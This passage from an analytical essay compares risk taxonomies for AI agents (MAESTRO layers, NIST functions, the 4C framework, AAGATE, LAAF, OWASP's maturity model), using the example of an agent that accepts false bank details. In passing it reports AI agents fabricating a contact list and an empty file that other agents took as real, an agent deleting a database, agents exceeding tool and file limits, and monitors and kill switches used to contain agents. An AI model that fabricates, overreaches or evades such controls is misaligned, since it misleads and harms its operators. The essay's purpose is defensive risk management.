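Sorting by layer lets an engineer trace a threat to a component and then to a control. In MAESTRO, the false bank details would probably go under data operations. The obvious controls are to limit who can write to the register and to record where each entry came from. An instruction to "manage the risk of supplier fraud" would give the engineer much less to start with.

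The loss happens in the payment tool, though, and rating each layer separately can miss that kind of harm, as with the false invoice. The usual response is to add a step that traces paths between layers. This works well here because data moves from the email to the register to the payment, and anyone who draws that route can see the danger.

Tracing gets harder as a system grows. With $m$ layers, there are

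$$m(m-1)$$

ways for a fault in one layer to do its harm in another. That is 42 for one agent with MAESTRO's original seven layers. Two such agents have 14 layers between them, which gives 182. A data-flow diagram rules out many of these, since no data passes between the layers. The team could also draw the second agent as a single box in the first one's ecosystem layer, which keeps the number low but hides whatever happens inside the box.

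Layers also have to change when architectures do, as when MAESTRO grew from seven layers to ten. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes only two "planes" for agent systems. One determines what may happen and on whose authority, and the other coordinates the work. In a small system both can run inside one process, so there may be no physical boundary between them. The paper reports no test results, but a company that adopted its proposal would have to re-sort every threat it had recorded by MAESTRO layer. Arguably, a map of the parts should change when the parts do. The extra work is reasonable for an engineering team, but the changes make it harder to compare this year's risks with last year's.

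### Harm without a faulty part

Harm can arise between agents that are each safe alone, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves. The paper counts a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. The proof uses two families of agents, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, each of which is safe alone on every input. A system containing $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ is unsafe exactly when $i = j$, so testing each agent alone would never reveal the dangerous pairs. The agents are artificial, so the proof doesn't indicate how common such pairs are in practice.

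The same paper also offers the best defence of sorting by layer, which is that a group of agents as a whole is just a bigger agent, so an analysis of the whole system should cover it. Tracing paths across every layer and every agent therefore fixes the fault in principle, but in practice someone has to recognise a dangerous path in advance.

Failures that spread across layers can be very hard to foresee, as a case described by Reid and colleagues shows. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment where they share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An analyst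 can trace the error afterwards from one model to the shared file to other models, but an agent creating a file would have looked harmless in every layer beforehand.

A second model that checks the first may also help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A checker could therefore approve the false bank details for the same reason the register agent accepted them, even if no component is broken.

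Other harm comes from disagreements between the people whom agents represent. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems. Users may share a resource, such as a queue for adding code to a project, but want different things from it. Tracing data between layers would show that two agents use the same queue, but not that their owners disagree about whose work should go first.

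### The 4C framework

Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, argue for categories that go beyond the parts of a system. They compare a group of agents to a human society and sort the group's risks into four dimensions. Their running example is a team of agents that responds to security incidents.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
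|---|---|---|
| Core | The software, memory, tools and permissions that agents run on | Logs from a compromised source hide an intrusion |
| Connection | How agents communicate, delegate and decide whom to trust | Agents repeat one agent's mistaken summary until it looks like a consensus |
| Cognition | How an agent forms its beliefs, goals and plans | An agent aims to close the ticket instead of resolving the incident |
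| Compliance | Laws, policies, approvals and audit | Nobody can reconstruct who authorised an action |

They argue that an agent can do harm using only authorised tools, because it has formed a false belief or trusted the wrong source. A team that sorts by parts tends to look for a broken or exposed part, but in the register example all the software works and the permissions are as intended. Connection leads to the more useful question of why the expenses assistant accepts a bank account from a stranger's email. Abuadbba and colleagues recommend that messages between agents carry the source of each claim and the evidence for it. If several agents repeat a claim that none has checked independently, the system should treat that as a warning.

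Connection overlaps with MAESTRO's ecosystem layer, and Compliance overlaps heavily with NIST's Govern function. Cognition is the main addition, but it is hard to act on because nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs the way they can inspect a database. The category may help a team notice a danger, but the fix often belongs in a technical layer. For example, the proposed controls for Cognition include separate permissions for reading and writing memory, which protect a component.

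The boundaries between the dimensions are also unclear. Abuadbba and colleagues put the Replit agent's deletion of a database under Cognition and a reported loss of files caused by Google's coding assistant under Compliance, but they give no rule that clearly separates the two cases. They call the framework conceptual and leave metrics and benchmarks to future work, so there is no evidence yet that teams find more threats with it.

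*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises frameworks organised around the model or its life cycle for dealing inadequately with collusion, cascading failures and memory poisoning. This criticism is less convincing against layer schemes for agents, since MAESTRO covers both memory poisoning and cascading failures.

### Which team owns an incident?

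Suppose the expenses assistant has paid the thief. The finance team runs the assistant, the purchasing team runs the register agent, and each agent did what its team built it to do. Iyer (2026) argues in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that neither policy frameworks nor threat lists establish which team owns the incident. NIST tells organisations to document responsibilities but leaves them to decide how to assign them. OWASP describes the attack but doesn't specify which manager should deal with it.

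Iyer modelled three kinds of team: one that builds ordinary software, a hybrid, and an "AI-native" team whose agents act without approval for each step. For every failure scenario, a team scores 0, 1 or 2 on whether it can detect the failure ($d$), contain it ($c$) and escalate it to a clear owner ($s$):

$$\tau = d + c + s$$

A total of 2 or less counts as low. The AI-native team had five low scores out of 15, and the other two teams had none, although the ordinary team faced only four scenarios because it has no agents. Iyer then gave the AI-native team owners for the agreed behaviour of each tool, the chain of actions an agent takes, and the boundary with other teams, and all five low scores disappeared.

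One boundary scenario resembles the register problem. A team updates its model, and the outputs become more variable while their average stays the same. Another team's software expects exact values, so it starts to fail. The first team sees nothing outside its limits, and the second team didn't cause the error it sees. Nobody detects the change, the first team can eventually undo it by hand, and no one clearly owns the incident, so $\tau = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1$.

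These scores come from a model, not from observations of real teams. Iyer defined the AI-native team as lacking those three owners, so adding them predictably helps, and Iyer acknowledges that the result depends on this premise. Three engineering managers recognised the model's elements in 90 of 94 ratings, which suggests that the problem is familiar but does not show how often it occurs.

Iyer's claim about the frameworks is easier to check because it only requires reading them, and it mostly holds. Politano's taxonomy is a partial exception, since it makes business managers responsible for events. Even under that taxonomy, finance and purchasing could each say the other was responsible for the event.

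A general taxonomy probably shouldn't name the team responsible for each risk, because one company's data team may be five teams in another and a single person in a small firm. But a company's own risk register can require an owner for every entry, including the links between components. Iyer suggests that the teams on both sides of a boundary jointly name its owner, who would have authority to fix problems on both sides. Here, purchasing could restore the old bank details but couldn't recover the money. Reid and colleagues similarly advise organisations to assign accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive act afterwards.

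### Five tests with the second agent

| Test | By function | By layer | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unlisted threats | Weak: both agents can pass review | Better, if the team traces the route between the agents | Evidence that new failures appear; argument about which scheme finds them |
| Choosing a control | Weak | Strong | Some evidence on where agents break rules; otherwise argument |
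| Naming an owner | Good for duties, weak for a shared incident | Weak: the route runs through two teams' layers | Argument and Iyer's model |
| Surviving a change of architecture | Strong | Adequate for this change, weaker over several years | Evidence from published versions |
| Reporting to a board or regulator | Strong, but can give false comfort | Weak | Argument |

There is good evidence that extra agents bring new failures. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 210 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare, and compared how well single agents and groups kept to their limits, with a score of 1 meaning no violations.

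| Limit | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools an agent may use | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Which files and records it may use | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| What information agents may share | No such rule | 0.58 |
| Which agents may communicate | No such rule | 0.84 |

A single agent has no other agent to leak information to, so a threat list written for it doesn't need to include the last two limits. Groups take more actions and have more complicated permissions, so they have more chances to break a rule. The drops in the first two rows therefore don't prove that each agent behaves worse in a group.

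*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often against safety-trained models inside multi-agent frameworks than against the same models alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives multi-agent risks their own category, on the grounds that tests of single agents can't predict them. None of this work compares a team that sorts by function with one that sorts by layer. Sorting by layer does better on the first test only because a team that draws the system's parts will probably also draw the link between them.

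Liu and colleagues also found that most of the information-sharing violations were leaks of sensitive content rather than messages to a forbidden recipient. Restricting which agents can talk would miss most of them, so a control has to examine what the agents send. An engineer working from a diagram can place such a check on a particular link. For the register, the check could hold any new account number until the clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

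Assigning an owner gets harder if the second agent belongs to someone else, such as a supplier. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or no common authority exists. In the last two cases, the company can't appoint an owner for both sides on its own. Both schemes start from a system the company is assumed to control, so it could complete every function and fill in every layer without noticing this problem.

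Both kinds of category can survive a change of architecture. NIST's four functions have stayed the same since 2023, and the Berkeley profile could add guidance for agents without renumbering anything. MAESTRO wouldn't need a new layer for the register agent, since its ecosystem layer already includes other agents. But functions last partly because they are vague, and categories that general may not help anyone notice when an architecture has changed. Functions can also become part of the architecture. Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal for cyber defence in which separate agents handle stages such as Detect and Respond, so a fault in the Detect agent would belong to both a function and a component.

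A board can understand a report that the company has listed, assessed and tested its new agent, but would struggle with seven lists of technical faults. Yet such a report on the register agent could be entirely accurate while the danger remained. Reid and colleagues recommend counting how many planted errors the reviewers catch, which would be more informative. For example, the company could report that the clerk stopped 12 of 20 false account changes. An EU bank's loss records also need an event type, which neither scheme supplies.

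## When should taxonomies be combined, and when kept separate?

An organisation can use both functions and layers. The company with the expenses assistant could assign work by NIST's functions, look for faults by MAESTRO's layers and report losses by its regulator's event types. It has to decide how closely to join the lists. A crosswalk links the categories of one list to those of another. A grid crosses two lists, so that every pair of categories has a cell. A risk register keeps one record for each risk event and labels it with categories from several lists.

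### Crosswalks and the detail they lose

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities, from four source lists, to controls in 25 frameworks. A team that follows one of these frameworks can look up which of that framework's controls address a given vulnerability, and which vulnerabilities it doesn't cover.

A bare link carries little information, though. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, explain NIST's method for drawing links, and they point out that a plain crosswalk records only that two items are related. One item could be part of the other, a step towards it, or merely on the same subject. They offer five more exact relations, which matter when a company wants to reuse an assessment:

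| Relation between requirements A and B | If the company has met A, has it met B? |
|---|---|
| A equals B | Yes |
| A is a superset of B (it contains all of B and more) | Yes |
| A is a subset of B | Only in part |
| A intersects with B (each has something the other lacks) | Only where they overlap |
| No relationship | No |

The relation also depends on whether the mapper compares wording or meaning. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks have almost the same requirement on managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". A mapper comparing wording would say the two requirements only intersect, while one comparing meaning would call them equal if both words cover the same people.

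Chaining links between standards is risky. Suppose standard A covers passwords and logging, B covers logging and backups, and C covers backups and staff training. A overlaps with B and B with C, but A and C have nothing in common. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

Most links between lists are many-to-many. Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, a design for a platform that governs agents, match their controls to both NIST's functions and the EU AI Act:

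| NIST function | Articles of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Govern | 9 (risk management), 12 (logs), 15 (cybersecurity) |
| Map | 10 (data governance) |
| Measure | 15 (cybersecurity) |
| Manage | 14 (human oversight), 15 (cybersecurity) |

This table has seven links, but a one-to-one version could keep at most four because there are only four functions. If it kept Article 15 under Measure, a security officer who looked up that article would find the method for scoring risks, but not the kill switch (Manage) or the checks on where software came from (Govern). Either Article 9 or Article 12 would also lose its only link.

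### A grid of seven layers and four functions

MAESTRO's original seven layers and NIST's four functions make a grid of 28 cells. Suppose the company has found three risks:

- **A:** the assistant pays the wrong account because of a false note in its memory.
- **B:** someone uses leaked credentials for the assistant's service account.
- **C:** a supplier's billing agent misleads the model into paying too much.

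A letter in a cell means that the company has recorded a task for that risk, under that function, at that layer.

| Layer | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | C | – | C | C |
| 2. Data operations | – | A | A | A |
| 3. Agent frameworks | – | A | A | A |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | B | B | – | B |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | – | – | – | – |
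| 6. Security and compliance | B | B | – | B |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | C | – | C | C |

The grid is useful because it reveals the ten empty cells, but an empty cell shows only that nobody made an entry. The gap under Measure at layer 4 may be real, because the company has no test for whether it would notice stolen credentials. The cell under Govern at layer 2 may be empty because a company-wide policy on data access already covers the assistant. All of layer 5 is blank, either because these three risks don't involve the logs or because nobody has asked what would happen if an intruder deleted some. A filled cell is also weak evidence, because somebody may have written down a task that nobody carried out.

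The choice of lists affects how useful the grid is. MAESTRO 2 has governance layers of its own, so crossing it with NIST's functions would put governance on both axes.

The grid is a bad place to count. Each of the three risks touches two layers and three functions, so the number of entries is

$$3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$$

There are still only three risks. Adding up the risks in each layer would give six, and adding them up by function would give nine. All four numbers could appear in reports about the same assistant.

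The totals also change for reasons unrelated to danger. If a new version of the layer scheme split data operations in two, risk A could touch three layers and fill nine cells instead of six, raising the total to 21 without any new risk. A serious risk confined to one layer and one function would add only one entry, while a minor one that crossed several layers could add a dozen.

### One record per risk event

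In a risk register, the same three risks take up three rows:

| Record | Risk event | Owner | Layers | Functions with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payment to the wrong account | Finance | 2, 3 | Map, Measure, Manage |
| B | Use of leaked credentials | Security | 4, 6 | Govern, Map, Manage |
| C | Overpayment to a supplier | Finance | 1, 7 | Govern, Measure, Manage |

The company counts rows, so extra labels can't inflate the total. It can add a column for the cause or the OWASP category and still have three risks. Attributes in the EU's scheme for banks may likewise overlap, because the count is based on event type.

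Anyone can generate a grid from a register to look for gaps, but the grid will be accurate only if the register is detailed enough. The labels for risk A would fill six cells even if the company's only test covered the memory store and not the agent framework. Labelling each task with its own layer and function avoids this.

The company also needs a rule for what counts as one event. Risks A and C both end in a bad payment, so the company could reasonably merge them into one record with two causes. Separate records make more sense here because the controls differ. Checking the account number would stop A but not C. Without this rule, finance and purchasing could each open a record for the same payment, which would again be counted twice.

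Some schemes keep one record per agent instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) draws on NIST, OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and other frameworks to score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, even if the other eleven scores are 1s and the average is only $14 / 12 \approx 1.17$.

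This stops an average from hiding a serious risk, but it crowds the top tier. Long-term memory alone scores 3, so a company with 30 agents that remember past sessions would have 30 top-tier agents and no help in deciding which to check first. ARC is meant for agents that an organisation builds itself, and the paper demonstrates it on an illustrative example. A record per agent could also miss dangers that arise between agents, such as when one agent enters false bank details and another sends money to that account. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which calls for caution but doesn't identify the problem.

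### AAGATE: a method for each function

AAGATE, by Huang and co-authors, puts a taxonomy of technical layers inside one of governance functions. It uses the seven layers of MAESTRO, which Huang introduced, to carry out NIST's Map function. For Measure, it combines OWASP's AIVSS, which scores a problem's severity, with a decision tree based on SSVC, a method from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute for choosing a response. For Manage, it follows a red-teaming guide from the Cloud Security Alliance. A second model re-examines what each high-risk agent plans to do, and a governing agent can cut off an agent's network access if it strays. For Govern, AAGATE adds its own controls, such as refusing to run unsigned software.

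In one of their examples, combined scoring separates a case of tool misuse from a supply-chain problem with almost the same conventional severity (9.4 and 9.3 out of 10). The agent-specific risk scores are 8.5 and 1.0, which makes the combined scores 8.7 and 5.0. The platform isolates the misused agent and revokes its credentials, but it only tracks and patches the supply-chain problem and notifies the owner.

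Huang and colleagues also provide tables that divide 40 activities, ten for each function, among ten roles. NIST leaves this work to each organisation, so the tables could save a company a lot of time, but they need checking first. One role, the governing agent, is a piece of software, yet the tables make it accountable for quarantining other agents. They also assign responsibility for triggering the kill switch, but make nobody accountable for the outcome.

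The paper includes screenshots of a prototype but no test results. Huang and colleagues call their selection of methods a "defensible hypothesis", which is fair. To test it, someone would have to compare the combination with its parts, for example by checking whether a team using MAESTRO alone would miss attacks that the full platform stops.

### LAAF: layers matched to whole functions

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on who should answer for harm from language-model applications. It arranges the results in four layers and matches each one to NIST's functions.

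| Layer | Who is accountable | NIST functions |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model and provenance | The model's provider, or whoever fine-tuned it | Map |
| Application logic and guardrails | The developer and the organisation that deploys the application | Map, Measure |
| Human oversight and review | The deploying organisation and a professional in the field | Manage |
| Governance, audit and redress | The deploying organisation | All four |

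Laid out as a grid, this has 16 cells, eight of them empty. One empty cell is where the Measure function meets the human oversight layer. But Chaturvedi and colleagues recommend tracking how often reviewers in that layer override the model and how long they take, which is measurement in the ordinary sense. A company that took the empty cell to mean there was nothing to measure would skip a useful check.

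The match only goes down to the level of functions, so readers can't use it to find a particular piece of NIST's guidance. A match to "all four" functions covers all 72 subcategories. Mappings differ even at this level. Chaturvedi and colleagues match the EU's rules on logging to Map and Measure, while Huang and colleagues put them under Govern. Both choices are reasonable, since someone has to require the logs and read them, but users of the two crosswalks would look for the same duty in different places.

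Chaturvedi and colleagues state that nobody has validated LAAF and that it doesn't cover agents. It assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. For an agent, they would replace this review with advance approval and a limit on the number of actions, and add ways to interrupt the agent and undo its actions. LAAF is therefore a useful example here of how to align layers with functions, but the company couldn't apply it unchanged to the expenses assistant.

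### OWASP's maturity model

According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the model OWASP released in June 2026 is a grid that sets six types of agent deployment against four levels of governance. The grid has no technical layers.

| Type | Deployment |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff use without approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that its vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | A vendor's platform that uses the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code |
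| AT3 | An agent that staff configure without writing code |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | An agent that the organisation built itself |

Governance runs from level 0, where the organisation hasn't recognised that agents bring separate risks, to level 3, where it monitors agents continuously and can pause them. Each of the 24 cells is green, yellow or red. An organisation with an agent in a red cell can add controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

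Each agent should have one type and one level, but some types overlap, so a count based on this grid could include the same agent twice. An agent that a company built to write and run code fits both AT4 and AT5, and a coding agent that staff use without approval fits both AT0 and AT4. A company that wants totals would need a rule, such as always choosing the type with the stricter requirements.

Infosecurity Magazine mentions no trial of the model. Help Net Security describes real incidents from the same OWASP report, which support the choice of risks but not the colours of the cells. Comparing how often agents in green and red cells cause incidents would test the colours directly.

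### Reasons to combine and reasons not to

The best reason to combine lists is to find gaps. OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* offers a two-way mapping between its Top 10 for agents and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A reader can use it to find threats that no AIUC-1 requirement addresses, and also to find requirements that address none of the ten threats and ask what they are for.

Combining lists also helps assign duties, as in AAGATE's tables, and avoid repeated assessments. A company that tests its permissions once could use the result for its security audit, its insurer and its customers' questionnaires. This works only if the test covers everything the other party asks for, so knowing exactly how two requirements relate matters more than knowing that they are linked.

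Legal definitions are one reason to keep taxonomies separate. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents and allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. When deciding what to report, a company shouldn't rely on a crosswalk that treats a "serious incident" as roughly the same as OWASP's "Rogue Agents". Taxonomies should also be kept separate when compiling statistics, because totals require mutually exclusive categories and most lists of agent threats overlap.

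A merged taxonomy is hard to maintain when different teams own parts of it. If the security team manages the threats and the compliance office manages the legal duties, each would need the other's agreement to change the combined list. With two linked lists, each team can update its own, although someone has to be responsible for the links.

Those links go out of date at different speeds. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, while NIST's four functions date from 2023, and NIST may split its incident guidance in two. Codes can also change meaning between editions. OWASP's code LLM05 means supply-chain security in AAGATE, but improper handling of outputs in LAAF, which uses the 2025 edition of the same Top 10. A risk register that stored the code without the edition would mix the two. OWASP's *Resources Library* now lists a 2026 edition as well.

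Dates change as well. LAAF, from August 2026, treats the EU's duties for high-risk systems as in force since 2 August. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July had already postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A small firm that relied on the table could have spent money to meet the wrong deadline.

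### A decision procedure

1. Name the decision and the person who has to make it. If one list is enough for that, use one list.
2. Copy any categories that a law, regulator or contract prescribes into a field of their own, word for word, with the version.
3. Open one record for each risk event and give it one owner.
4. Add labels from another list only if someone will search or sort by them.
5. Use a crosswalk to reuse assessments, and record the exact relation. Use a grid to look for gaps, and count the records instead of the cells.
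6. Check the labels and links again when a list changes or when the agent gets new tools or permissions.

Labels for seven layers would be of little use to a ten-person travel agency that buys an agent to answer customers' emails, because the agency can't inspect the model, the agent framework or the vendor's servers. The vendor controls the agent completely, so it is AT1 in OWASP's model. The agency's owner has to decide what the agent may read and whether to keep using it. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, an organisation can't give orders to the company that provides its model. It can only choose another model, negotiate the contract and rely on the provider's legal duties.

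A spreadsheet with perhaps ten records would do, with an extra label showing whether each task belongs to the agency or the vendor. For the event "passport details go to the wrong customer", the agency's task is to keep passport scans out of the agent's reach, and the vendor's is to report leaks within a time set by the contract. The legal definition of a data breach goes in its own field. If the agency's governance is too weak for the agent, cutting permissions is likely to cost much less than continuous monitoring. Moving to a platform that draws on the agency's own booking data would make the agent AT2, and the owner should then go through the records again.

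A laboratory that tests frontier agents needs more labels, because different teams look after its models, servers and monitoring. Layers show which team has to fix a problem, and functions show who may approve or stop a test. The laboratory also has a stronger reason not to count cells, because the Hugging Face attack involved six of MAESTRO's layers and three of NIST's functions, and a full grid would record that one incident as 18 entries.

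The laboratory should use separate fields to record whether each event meets the US agencies' definition of a control incident and what the laboratory thinks caused it. Investigators may revise the cause for months, and the count of control incidents shouldn't change each time they reword it. The laboratory should add a third field for any incident report that EU law requires from the provider of a model with systemic risk.

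Earlier warnings should have their own records, linked to the main one. Merging OpenAI's warnings from May and June into the record of the July attack, for example, would make it harder to see who knew what and when. A grid is still worth drawing before a test begins. An empty cell under Manage for the agent ecosystem would prompt someone to ask how the laboratory would stop a group of agents that had started working together.
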